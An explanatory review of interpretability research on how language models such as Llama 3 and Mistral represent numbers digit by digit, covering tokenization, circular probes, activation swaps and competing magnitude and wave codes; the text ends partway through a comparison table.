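# Digit-by-Digit Number Representations in Language Models

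## How language models take in numbers and how researchers read them

A large language model is a neural network that developers train on text to predict what comes next. The model represents all text, including numbers, as long lists of numerical values. In a digit-by-digit representation, these values encode each digit of a number separately, so 375 is encoded as 3 in the hundreds place, 7 in the tens and 5 in the units. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) reported this arrangement in two open models, Llama 3 8B from Meta and Mistral 7B from the French company Mistral. ("8B" and "7B" stand for 8 billion and 7 billion parameters, the values that training adjusts.) Other researchers have since asked whether models also add numbers digit by digit, and whether the arrangement explains the models' mistakes.

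Most of the evidence comes from open models with 2 to 70 billion parameters, because outside researchers need a model's parameters to record and alter what happens inside it. The usual task is a sum that the model answers at once, without writing out any steps, which *All for One* (Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues, 2025) calls mental math.

### From characters to tokens

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens from a fixed list, called the vocabulary, and replaces each token with an integer ID. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) compared fourteen tokenizers with vocabularies ranging from 259 to more than 256,000 tokens.

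Tokenizers differ in how they split numbers. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) describes the early practice as haphazard. GPT-3 used byte pair encoding, which makes tokens out of frequent character sequences, so 710 might get its own token while 711 did not. Developers then moved to more regular schemes. PaLM, Mistral and the first two generations of Llama gave every digit its own token. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 have a token for every string of one, two or three digits and split longer numbers into threes from the left, so 1337 becomes 133 and 7. Llama 3 also has a single token for each number from 0 to 999, while the Qwen models still give each digit its own token. Commercial developers do not always publish their tokenizers, but *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) gives token counts for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Fable 5.1. The count rises at the first digit of a long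 number and at every third digit after that, as it would if both models group digits in threes.

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, use the prompt "347 + 231 =" to show the difference:

- Llama 3 8B, with multi-digit tokens, receives four tokens: 347, +, 231, =
- Gemma 2 9B, with single-digit tokenization, receives eight: 3, 4, 7, +, 2, 3, 1, =

The model then looks up each ID in a table to get a vector, the token's embedding. Training sets the values in this table without reference to the quantity a token stands for, as Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu (2026) point out in *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models*. Any relation between the embeddings of 153 and 154 therefore has to come from how the two tokens occur in text.

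### Layers, hidden states and the next token

The embeddings pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama 3 8B. After each layer the model holds one vector per token position, called the hidden state. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying the insides of models, write the work of a layer as a sum:

new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + MLP output

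Attention moves information between positions. At each position, it compares the hidden state with those at that position and all earlier ones, turns the comparisons into weights, and adds a weighted mix of information from those positions. In "347 + 231 =", information about 231 therefore can't reach the position of 347, but information about both numbers can reach the final "=".

The multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately. It multiplies the hidden state by a matrix to get a much longer list of values, applies a nonlinear function to them, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original size. The entries of the longer list are the MLP neurons. Because each layer adds to the hidden state rather than replacing it, information added by one layer can remain available to later layers.

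For short sums, it is fairly clear where this happens. Mamidanna and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B sums of three numbers between 0 and 100 and blocked the exchange of information between tokens in the early layers by replacing each hidden state with its average over many other prompts that had the same token in the same place. The model kept its accuracy with nearly half of its layers blocked. It then needed only two layers in which the last token could attend to the others, and the remaining layers finished the sum at the last position alone. With these restrictions, the model still got 99.5% of the sums that the full model had answered correctly, though only 85% when the sum had two numbers. Baeumel and colleagues found the same transfer to the last position in three-digit addition. The second number arrives there at layer 15 and the first at layer 16, and MLP neurons then work out the result.

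After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. Experimenters usually take the most probable token as the answer. Llama 3 has to produce 578 as one token, so it must compute all three digits before producing any of them. Gemma 2 first produces only the 5, which is added to the prompt, then runs again for the 7 and again for the 8. Baeumel and colleagues argue that the two models have in effect learned different tasks, since Gemma 2 can leave most of the sum to later runs.

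### Column sums and carries

Schoolbook addition works on one place at a time. In 347 + 415 = 762, for example, the units add up to 7 + 5 = 12, so the units digit of the answer is 2 and a 1 carries to the tens. The tens add up to 4 + 1 = 5, and the carried 1 makes 6. The hundreds add up to 3 + 4 = 7.

The column sum is the sum of the digits in one place before adding any carry from the right. In this example, the column sums are 12, 5 and 7, starting from the units. The carry is the whole number that passes to the next column. If *s* is the column sum and *c* is the incoming carry, the digit of the answer is (*s* + *c*) mod 10, the remainder after division by 10, and the outgoing carry is (*s* + *c*) divided by 10 and rounded down. The carry is always 0 or 1 when adding two numbers, but it can reach 2 when adding three, as in 9 + 9 + 9 = 27.

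In 347 + 231 = 578, no column adds up to 10 or more, so each digit of the answer depends only on its own column. Baeumel and colleagues used sums like this in their main experiments to study each place in isolation. A carry makes a digit depend on columns to its right as well. Carries move from right to left, but a model with single-digit tokens has to produce the leftmost digit first.

### Probes

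A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a chosen quantity from a hidden state. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies the hidden state by a matrix and adds a constant to each result. A linear probe for the tens digit would produce ten scores, one for each digit from 0 to 9, and predict the digit with the highest score. Training changes the probe but not the language model.

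Levy and Geva fed each whole number up to 2,000 to the model as text, with nothing around it, and recorded the hidden state at the last token in every layer. They trained their probes on 1,800 of the numbers and tested them on the other 200. The held-out numbers matter because hidden states are so long that a probe has thousands of adjustable values of its own, and with that many it could simply memorize the training examples. To succeed on a number that it has never met, it needs something that the hidden states of 375, 78 and 1271 have in common and that marks a 7 in the tens place. (Levy and Geva mainly used circular probes, which read the digit from an angle instead of ten scores.)

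Accuracy also needs a baseline, since guessing gets one digit in ten right. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports Cohen's kappa, a rescaled accuracy on which 0 means chance and 100% means perfect, averaged over 30 runs with different random seeds and data splits. Barez and colleagues also recommend a control task, in which researchers retrain the probe on the same inputs with random labels. If the probe does nearly as well on the random labels, its success on the real ones is weak evidence about the model.

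Even an accurate probe shows only that the information is present in the hidden state. Later layers may never use that information, or the probe may be detecting something that merely correlates with the digit. The probe may also be computing the digit itself. If a hidden state held only the magnitude 375, a probe with several layers could learn to extract the 7 by something like division, and its success would reflect the probe's arithmetic rather than the model's storage. A linear probe could not do this from a single magnitude, because the tens digit repeatedly climbs from 0 to 9 and drops back as numbers grow. This is a good reason to keep probes simple. A probe's failure is not conclusive either, because the information may be present in a form that the probe cannot read.

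### Activation swaps

To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers change it and watch the answer. The standard method is activation patching, here called an activation swap. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out the procedure, which with a pair of sums from Baeumel and colleagues goes as follows:

1. Run the model on a source prompt, "261 + 512 =", and save its activations. The answer is 773.
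2. Run it on a base prompt, "347 + 231 =". The answer is 578.
3. Run the base prompt again, but overwrite some chosen activations with the saved ones and let the rest of the computation go on as usual.
4. Compare the new answer with 578 and 773.

If the answer moves toward 773, the overwritten activations carried information about the numbers in the sum, and later parts of the model used it. Baeumel and colleagues traced the arrival of the two numbers to layers 15 and 16 by swapping the output of one attention block at a time.

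A narrower swap can be more informative. When they overwrote only the MLP neurons that they had linked to the units digit, the answer in this example became 573, with the hundreds and tens of the base prompt and the units of the source. This answer is wrong for both sums and is hard to explain unless those neurons controlled the units digit and had little effect on the others. Researchers can also combine the two methods by swapping only the part of the hidden state that a probe reads, which tests the probe's finding directly.

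Swaps can reveal only what differs between the two prompts, so a swap between 347 + 231 and 347 + 232 gives no information about the hundreds. Heimersheim and Nanda also warn of backup components, which are normally inactive but compensate when another part fails. In one case they cite, the backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so a small change in the answer does not prove that a component was unimportant.

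### Three ways to store 375

A model might store 375 as a single magnitude, like a point on a ruler. Its neighbors would then be 374 and 376, and addition would be like laying two lengths end to end. The weakness of this scheme is its imprecision, since a 1% error moves 375 by almost 4, which is small enough for a rough comparison but too large for an exact sum.

A language model might instead store 375 as a string of symbols, 3, 7, 5, much as it would store the spelling of a word. The string records the order of the digits but not the value of each one. The 3 comes first in both 375 and 3750, but it means three hundred in one and three thousand in the other. Lining up the first symbols to add 24 to 375 would put the 2 under the 3, adding tens to hundreds.

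If the model stored a digit for each place, it would represent 375 as 3 hundreds, 7 tens and 5 units. To add 24, it could line up the 2 with the 7, as column addition requires. A small disturbance to the representation might not change any digit. The neighbors of 375 in this scheme include 275 and 385, because each differs from it by one step in a single place, even though they differ from it in value by 100 and 10.

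A model could represent a number in more than one of these ways. Levy and Geva say that other representations of the same number may exist alongside the digits they found.

Storing digits seems natural for a model with single-digit tokens, since the digits arrive separately and the model only has to gather them and keep track of their places. It is less clear why Llama 3 would store digits, because it receives 375 as one token whose ID is an arbitrary label. The label doesn't show that 375 contains a 7 or that 271 does too. The answer 578 is also one token. In principle, the model could treat all three-digit numbers as unrelated and memorize the answer to each pair, which would mean about half a million pairs for answers below 1,000. Memorization alone cannot explain how Llama 3 8B gets roughly half of all sums of seven two-digit numbers right, because Levy and Geva count some 10<sup>14</sup>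 such problems, far more than any training text could contain. But the model could do equally well by representing each number's magnitude precisely enough, without storing 3, 7 and 5 separately. Levy and Geva included Mistral 7B for comparison because its single-digit tokens should encourage it to store digits, while Llama 3's tokens do not.

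## One circle for each digit

Levy and Geva posted their study in October 2024 and published it in April 2025 at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference. They trained a probe with only two outputs for each decimal place and used it to read every digit of most numbers up to 2,000. Their work followed an earlier discovery about the units digit alone.

### Earlier evidence for the units digit

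In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) studied how language models count upward. Each attention block contains several heads, which are attention units that work in parallel. In models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters, Gould and colleagues found heads that turn an item in an ordered list into the next one, such as Monday into Tuesday or 13 into 14.

To learn what such a head responds to, they took one from Pythia 1.4B, a small open model, and examined the vectors it receives for different tokens. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each vector as a sum of a few directions from a learned list. For each number token, they then removed one direction at a time and recorded which removal most harmed the model's prediction of the next number. Numbers with the same last digit, such as 3, 13, 23 and 93, usually had the same most important direction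 (58.5% of them on average). This gave ten directions, one for each last digit, which they call mod-10 features.

A linear probe gave similar evidence. Gould and colleagues trained it on the tokens for 0 to 500 and tested it on 102 tokens that were not ordinary numerals, including number words, Roman numerals, months and days. It gave the right units digit for 94 of them, including 2 for both "February" and "twelve". Changing the features also changed the head's output. Subtracting the feature for 5 from "fifth" and adding the one for 7 made "eighth" the head's top-ranked ordinal.

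Gould and colleagues trained probes for *n* mod T with every T from 2 to 25. On held-out numerals, T = 10 tied with 2, 4, 5 and 20 for the top score, and on the other tokens it had the highest score. For the months, where 12 would seem the natural choice, the mod-10 probe got ten of the twelve right and the mod-12 probe got eight. These results concern only the last digit, a feature shared by numbers such as 2, 32 and 172. They did not look for representations of other digits, such as the 7 in 172.

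### How the circular probe works

Levy and Geva looked for the digits in every place. They used a circular probe, a design that Engels and colleagues had used to study days of the week and months. It assigns each digit *t* in base *b* a target point on a circle of radius 1:

circle<sub>b</sub>(*t*) = [cos(2π*t*/*b*), sin(2π*t*/*b*)]

In base 10, the ten targets are 36° apart. The digit 0 is at 0°, 1 is at 36°, and so on up to 9 at 324°, which is next to 0.

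The probe itself is a matrix **P** with two rows and *d* columns, where *d* is the length of the hidden state (4,096 in Llama 3 8B). Multiplying a hidden state **h** by **P** gives two coordinates, which are a point in a plane. Training chooses the matrix that minimizes the total squared distance between these points and their targets:

sum over the training numbers of ‖**Ph** − circle<sub>b</sub>(*t*)‖²

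Levy and Geva fitted a separate matrix for each place, each layer and each base. To read a digit, they took the angle of the point and converted it:

digit = *b* × angle / 360°, rounded to the nearest whole number

The distance of the point from the center has no effect on the result. For 375 in base 10, the three probes should give these angles:

- Units: the digit 5 is at 180°, the point (−1, 0)
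- Tens: the digit 7 is at 252°, the point (−0.31, −0.95)
- Hundreds: the digit 3 is at 108°, the point (−0.31, 0.95)

Each angle can be off by up to 18° in either direction without changing the decoded digit. If the tens probe gives 240°, the formula yields 6.7, which still rounds to 7. At 230° it yields 6.4, which rounds to 6, so 375 is decoded as 365. All three probes project the same hidden state, each onto its own plane.

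Only the score on the 200 held-out numbers matters, because each row of **P** has 4,096 adjustable values and can in general fit all 1,800 training targets exactly.

### Accuracy by base

Levy and Geva counted a number as correct only if the probes got all of its digits right. Average accuracy on the test numbers, from the third layer onward, was 0.91 in Llama 3 8B and 0.92 in Mistral 7B. They repeated the experiment in other bases, where the same number has different digits (375 is 3000 in base 5). The table gives the accuracy for each base and the maximum number of digits in a number below 2,000.

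| Base | Digits needed | Llama 3 8B, average | Llama 3 8B, best layer | Mistral 7B, average | Mistral 7B, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 7 | 4 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
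| 9 | 4 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| **10** | **4** | **0.91** | **0.96** | **0.92** | **1.00** |
| 11 | 4 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| 12 | 4 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 13 | 3 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| 14 | 3 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 1000 | 2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| 2000 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.03 |

In Mistral's best layer, the base-10 probes read all 200 test numbers correctly. Choosing the best of about thirty layers on the same 200 numbers slightly inflates the score for every base, so the averages across layers are more reliable. An average above 0.9 also means that the digits stay readable through most of the network.

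The Llama result is the more surprising of the two, because Llama's tokens do not show their digits. But about half of the numbers in the experiment are above 999, and Llama 3 splits these into two tokens, so 1337 becomes 133 and 7. The second token is the units digit. The first token also begins 1330, 1331 and several other numbers in the training set, so a probe could learn to recognize 133 as a whole without finding its digits. This shortcut cannot explain the full score. Even if the probes had read every two-token number correctly, an overall score of 0.91 would require them to get about 82% of the single-token numbers right too. A held-out number such as 375 shares no token with any training number, so the probe must use something the model has learned about 375.

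The same point answers part of an objection from *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026). That study trained probes on networks that had learned a task with base-8 digits, and on an untrained copy. Probes on both scored perfectly for *n* mod 8, because the last input digit alone determines it. Probes also read such remainders from an untrained Pythia 160M well above chance. The study concludes that decodable digits are evidence of learning only if they beat an untrained network and a probe on the raw input. Levy and Geva report neither comparison. This leaves a real gap in the evidence for Mistral, because its digits arrive as separate tokens and even random layers may pass some of them along. The gap matters much less for Llama's single-token numbers, because an untrained Llama would give 375 a random embedding unrelated to those of 371 and 275.

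### Whether base 10 really stands out

Scoring whole numbers penalizes small bases, because their numbers have more digits and one wrong digit makes the whole number wrong. A number below 2,000 can have eleven digits in base 2. If errors in different places were independent, Llama's 0.16 in base 2 would correspond to about 85% accuracy per digit, since 0.85 to the eleventh power is about 0.17. Its 0.91 in base 10 would correspond to about 98%. The gap per digit is therefore much smaller than the gap in the table, although random guessing gets half of binary digits right and only a tenth of decimal digits.

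The bases close to 10 give a fairer comparison. Bases 7, 8, 9, 11 and 12 also need up to four digits, and bases 13 and 14 need only three. The tolerance is also similar, at 20° in base 9 and about 16° in base 11. A blind guess has the same 1 in 2,000 chance of getting every digit right in all of them. Yet none of these bases averages above 0.12, so the number of digits cannot explain why base 10 does so much better.

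Base 5 is the exception, with averages of 0.67 and 0.72. Levy and Geva note the high score without explaining it. A possible reason is that 5 divides 10, so the last decimal digit determines the last base-5 digit. The last two decimal digits also determine the last two base-5 digits, because 25 divides 100. If *u* is the units digit and *t* the tens digit, the second base-5 digit from the right is 2*t* mod 5 when *u* is below 5, and (2*t* + 1) mod 5 otherwise. A model that represents decimal digits therefore has most of the information a base-5 probe needs. Base 6 needs the same number of digits as base 5, but 6 does not divide 10, and its scores are 0.05 and 0.02.

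Testing only the last digit removes the problem of length altogether. Fu and colleagues trained linear probes to find *n* mod T from the embeddings of single-token numbers, and scored them with Cohen's kappa to correct for guessing. For Llama 3 8B they found the following:

| T | Kappa (%) |
|---|---|
| 2, 5 and 10 | 100.0 |
| 3 | 99.8 |
| 6 | 97.4 |
| 4 | 82.0 |
| 8 | 54.5 |
| 9 | 10.5 |
| 7 | −10.2 |

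For the last digit alone, base 10 is no better than base 2 or 5, and base 3 is almost as good. Base 2's lower score on whole numbers must therefore come from the higher digits, at least for these single-token numbers. Bases 7 and 9 fail even on the last digit. The differences between bases may also be smaller in larger models. In DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters), Fu and colleagues measured a kappa of 84.4% for *n* mod 7 and 92.0% for *n* mod 9. Levy and Geva compared bases on whole numbers only in models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

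The score is near zero in base 2000, where each number is a single digit with its own point on one large circle. Levy and Geva conclude that a direct circular code for the value is too inaccurate for arithmetic. But neighboring numbers on this circle are only 0.18° apart, which leaves a tolerance of 0.09°, two hundred times smaller than in base 10. The failure therefore rules out only a very precise circle. The hidden state almost certainly still contains the value, because it contains all of the digits. With other kinds of probe, *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) recovered the exact integer from the embeddings of number tokens with very high accuracy in almost every case.

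A straight line can even be enough to represent small quantities. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) gave six open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters a row of identical items to count. When the row was short enough for the model to count, a linear readout from the early layers, rounded to the nearest integer, matched the true count 69% to 96% of the time.

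### Layers, directions and number words

The circular probes do poorly in the first three layers and much better after that, though their performance varies considerably from layer to layer. Levy and Geva attribute the poor early results to numbers that span several tokens. The probe looks only at the last token, and the model needs a few layers to move information about the earlier tokens to that position. The results of Fu and colleagues fit this explanation. Single-token numbers need no such transfer, and their units digit is perfectly readable in Llama 3 8B before the first layer.

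Levy and Geva describe the circles for different digit places as orthogonal, meaning that their planes are at right angles. If so, moving a number around its tens circle would not change its units or hundreds readings. They also report that the two directions within a single probe are approximately orthogonal, and they relied on this when they flipped digits inside the model to see whether its output changed. They give no measured angles for either claim. Near-orthogonality would also be weak evidence of any special arrangement, because two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space are almost always within a few degrees of a right angle.

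In a more informative test, Levy and Geva applied the probes they had trained on numerals to Llama's hidden states for the words "zero" to "fifty", without further training. Accuracy depended heavily on the layer and peaked at 68.6% (35 of the 51 words) in layer 14. Random guessing would get about one word right. The probes therefore detect something that the numeral 22 and the word "twenty-two" have in common, which cannot be the written symbol 2. The task is easier than it might be, though, because "twenty-two" itself names a tens digit and a units digit.

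### Whether the digits lie on a circle

A successful circular probe does not prove that the hidden states form a circle. If the hidden states for the ten digits formed tight clusters in unrelated directions, a linear map could still place the clusters around a circle, and it could do so equally well with the digits in any order. Training probes on circles with the digits scrambled and seeing whether accuracy falls would test this directly, but Levy and Geva do not report such a test.

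Levy and Geva's main evidence for the circular shape comes from principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. The analysis is not given the digits, so it cannot impose a circle on them. They applied it to Llama's layer 2 hidden states for the numbers 0 to 999 and plotted the first two directions. The numbers formed two half circles, one for 0 to 99 and one for all the numbers, with values increasing clockwise along each. Levy and Geva take this as a sign that at least the tens and hundreds digits are represented circularly. The plot is not decisive, since a single magnitude laid out along a curve would look much the same.

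A second plot, for layer 5, is better evidence. It shows the average hidden state for each tens digit, so 101 and 406 count toward the same average. Averaging removes most of the influence of the hundreds digit, and the ten averages still form a circular pattern.

Levy and Geva also found that linear probes followed the same trends as circular ones but were less accurate. This may be because the digits really are arranged in a circle, or it may be an effect of the probes' targets. Neighboring digits are a ninth of the full range apart on a line from 0 to 9, but almost a third of the diameter apart on a circle. If the linear probes used targets on a line, the circular probes had more room for error regardless of how the digits are actually arranged.

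Later work suggests that a plain circle is too simple. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (Kumar, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) compared several shapes for the quantities involved in two-digit addition and multiplication, including the digits of the answer, using hidden states at the final "=" in GPT-J 6B, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B. In the 338 cases where the evidence clearly favored one exact shape, it was always either a torus, which combines two circles with different periods, or a ribbon, a helix whose radius changes with the value. Both shapes contain circular motion, so the result refines the digit circle more than it contradicts it.

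Kumar and colleagues then tested whether each shape belonged to the quantity they had probed. They removed the directions of related quantities from the hidden states and fitted the shapes again. In 81% of 1,330 tests, support for the shape did not increase, and they classed the shape as inherited from the related quantities. This is partly expected for the digits of an answer, since the operands' digits determine them. But a circle found for one digit during a calculation may come from another digit. Levy and Geva's numbers appeared alone in the prompt, so there were no operands or carries from which they could inherit a shape.

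### Digits in later models

Fu and colleagues could read the units digit in all eight pretrained models they tested, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to DeepSeek-V3. The kappa for *n* mod 10 was at least 99.4% in every model. Two of the eight, Mamba 2.8B and Falcon-Mamba 7B, do not use attention and instead pass information along the text through a running state.

Most of the evidence on higher digit places concerns the answers to sums. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) examined the hundreds digit of three-digit answers in Gemma, which tokenizes each digit separately. In the deeper layers, the hidden states formed clear clusters by digit, arranged in a circle, so the researchers used a circular probe as one of their methods.

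Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied longer answers one digit at a time. They gave Qwen3-4B 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers and recorded the final layer as the model produced each digit. Probes could read the correct digit, the digit the model was about to write, the column sum and the incoming carry from the same hidden state. On a two-dimensional map, the states formed ten clusters, one for each output digit. The clusters are unsurprising, because the final layer has to separate the ten digits to choose one. Finding the column sum and the carry is more informative, because the model never writes them down.

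In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found a circle for the units digit of a sum at layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, alongside circles with periods 2 and 5. They trained probes on ordinary additions, and the same circles appeared when they applied the probes to questions such as which month comes six months after August. August is the eighth month, so the model computes 6 + 8 = 14, with a 4 in the units place, and converts the 14 into February only in later layers.

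## Digit circles compared with codes for the whole number

A circle for the tens digit does not prove that a model stores tens digits, because a probe might be extracting the digit from a code for the value of the whole number. Researchers have proposed several such codes. Some place each number on a line by its size, and others describe it with a set of repeating waves, which are very hard to tell apart from digit circles.

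### Magnitude on a line

Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, gave Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B 9,000 addition problems, 1,000 for each number length from 2 to 10 digits. At each layer they trained a linear probe to predict the logarithm of each number in the problem. In every layer, the predictions correlated strongly with the true values, but fewer than half came within 1% of the right number. Adding a layer to the probes did not improve the results.

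When numbers cover a wide range, a probe's predictions can correlate strongly with the true values and still have large errors. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) reports that linear probes for the logarithm explained more than 99.8% of the variance in Mistral 7B on synthetic data, even when the data mixed ordinary and scientific notation. The results were noisier on text from research papers. For numbers with 2 to 10 digits, as in the data of Zhu and colleagues, a probe that explains 99.8% of the variance would still have a typical error of about 30%. A probe with that error still gives a sense of scale but is far too imprecise to recover the digits of 375.

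Zhu and colleagues also tested whether Mistral uses the magnitude. When they pushed the hidden state along the probe's direction in layers 14 to 19, the answer grew in 73% of cases. They counted any larger answer as a success, so the result shows that the push influences the answer's size, but not that it controls the exact value.

Another of their experiments suggests that Mistral uses separate digits. In the sum 5678 + 1234, they replaced the activations at one digit of 5678 with those from a run on 9999 + 1234. Replacing them at the 6 gave 7212, the answer to 5978 + 1234. A probe at that position can read the number formed by the digits so far, which is 56 in one run and 99 in the other. But the swap changed only the 6, so the model evidently did not use this number. Mistral receives each digit as its own token, however, so the result may not apply to Llama 3.

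In a later study, *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) measured the distances between hidden states for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, mainly in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Logarithmic spacing fitted better than linear spacing in all 16 of the later layers. Differences in log magnitude explained 55–63% of the variation in distance, while differences in the number of digits explained 8–15%. Cacioli concludes that digit structure is real but secondary to magnitude. However, the number of digits reflects only a number's length, not which digits it contains. A digit circle could also have little effect on the distances between these numbers, because only 15 and 150 have a nonzero digit after the first.

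### Numbers as strings

Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, asked six models to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3, Mixtral 8x22B and two sizes of Llama 3.1. The researchers compared the ratings with the difference in the numbers' log magnitudes and with the edit distance between their digit strings, which is the smallest number of characters to insert, delete or replace to turn one string into the other.

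On average, log magnitude alone explained 61% of the variation in the ratings, edit distance alone 21%, and the two together 73%. Edit distance alone explained 16% when the numbers appeared in the prompt as integers in code, such as int(375), and 31% when they appeared as strings, such as str(375). Linear probes in layer 25 of Llama 3.1 8B could also estimate both distances for a pair of numbers, with a correlation of 0.92 for log magnitude and 0.65 for edit distance.

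The models sometimes chose the wrong number because its digits resembled the target's. Marjieh and colleagues asked them which of two test tubes was closer to a required concentration, such as 685 or 791 parts per million when the target was 785. Llama 3.1 8B chose the wrong tube, the one with similar digits, 37% of the time, the 70B version 11% and GPT-4o 0.02%. With five-digit numbers, the rates rose to 47%, 19% and 0.4%.

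These results suggest that individual digits affect how models compare numbers, but they are not evidence of circles. Both 385 and 325 are at an edit distance of 1 from 375 because each differs from it by one digit, but on the tens circle, 385 is one step away and 325 is on the opposite side.

### Numbers as waves

A wave of period T places a number *n* at an angle of 360° × *n*/T on a circle, so the same angles return every T numbers. Unlike a digit circle, it moves a little with every step in the value. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found that a small set of periods dominates the number embeddings of GPT-2 XL and other models. Long periods give the approximate size of a number, and short ones give remainders, such as whether it is odd or even. (A strong period does not guarantee that a linear probe can separate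 the remainders, as Fu and colleagues later showed.)

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combined waves with a line. They studied GPT-J 6B, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and modeled the hidden state for *n* as a mixture of nine quantities:

*n*, and cos(2π*n*/T) and sin(2π*n*/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

With a single period, this shape is a helix, which circles as it moves forward. Researchers tested it by running GPT-J on a sum and replacing the first number's hidden state with the helix's prediction for a different number. At the best layer, this raised the new answer's score 86% as much as inserting the real hidden state did. The waves without the line achieved 82%, and a polynomial with nine terms achieved 37%. But on three of five other tasks, the helix did worse than a general-purpose summary of the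 same size, so the hidden states probably contain number information that the helix leaves out.

The period of 100 is the least certain part of the fitted model and the one that could be mistaken for a tens digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark chose it partly for its strength and because people write numbers in base 10. Over the numbers 0 to 99, this wave makes exactly one turn, so the fit can't show whether it repeats. GPT-J's representations jump at 100 along their main direction of variation, which they take as a sign that the model represents three-digit numbers differently. Feucht and colleagues used a wider range, with sums up to 398 in Llama 3.1 8B. Besides the short periods of 2, 5 and 10, they found a clear wave with a period of 20 and a strong but more diffuse signal at longer periods, including 50 and 100. Some blurring is expected because a wave of period 100 completes only four turns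 in that range.

Sine and cosine waves can also identify a number exactly. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Marek Kadlčík and colleagues recovered integers from the embeddings of models in the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families, all of which have one token for each number from 0 to 999. Their probe reduces an embedding to 100 values, compares these with a combination of sines and cosines for each of the 1,000 candidates, and picks the best match. They tested it on numbers that were not in its training set, and it consistently beat probes based on a line, a logarithm or binary digits. It scored zero on random vectors and shuffled embeddings.

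OLMo 2 32B was an exception. The sine probe decoded its irregular embeddings poorly, yet the model got only 0.05% of additions wrong. A model can therefore add well without wave-like embeddings, although its later layers may still form wave-like representations.

Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, extended the work to hidden states, using numbers in ordinary text about subjects such as medicine and cooking. Their probe learns the frequency *f*, phase φ and amplitude *a* of each wave. If *z*<sub>j</sub> is the *j*th value that the probe extracts from the hidden state, the score for a candidate number *r* is

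score(*r*) = sum over *j* of *z*<sub>j</sub> × *a*<sub>j</sub> × sin(φ<sub>j</sub> + *f*<sub>j</sub>*r*)

In six models, sine probes identified the exact number more than 90% of the time in most layers, and did worst in the first and last layers. A probe trained on one layer of the smallest Llama model also worked on most of its other layers. "Universal" in the title refers mainly to a comparison of embeddings, in which Štefánik and colleagues ranked the frequencies by strength in eight models. The top 63 were the same in all eight, which was not true for randomly chosen tokens.

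### How closely a wave imitates a digit circle

For the units digit, a digit circle is identical to a wave of period 10 in the whole number. The circle puts the units digit *u* at 36° × *u*, and the wave puts the whole number *n* at 36° × *n*. Since *n* and *u* differ by a multiple of 10, the two angles differ by complete turns. An experiment on the units digit alone therefore cannot distinguish a digit code from a wave code.

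The tens digit is different. The digit circle puts a tens digit *t* at 36° × *t*, and a wave of period 100 advances by 3.6° with every number:

- Digit circle: 36° × *t*
- Wave of period 100: 36° × *t* + 3.6° × *u*

For 375, the digit circle gives 252° and the wave gives 270°. The wave matches the digit's angle at 370 and is 32.4° ahead at 379, with an average lead of 16.2°. If a probe turns every angle back by this average, the wave is never more than 16.2° from the correct digit, which is within the tolerance of 18°. The circular probe of Levy and Geva can learn this rotation because its matrix can turn the plane by any angle. The table shows the result for ten numbers with a 7 in the tens place.

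| Number | Angle on the wave | After turning back 16.2° | Angle ÷ 36° | Distance from a misreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 370 | 252.0° | 235.8° | 6.55 | 1.8° |
| 371 | 255.6° | 239.4° | 6.65 | 5.4° |
| 372 | 259.2° | 243.0° | 6.75 | 9.0° |
| 373 | 262.8° | 246.6° | 6.85 | 12.6° |
| 374 | 266.4° | 250.2° | 6.95 | 16.2° |
| 375 | 270.0° | 253.8° | 7.05 | 16.2° |
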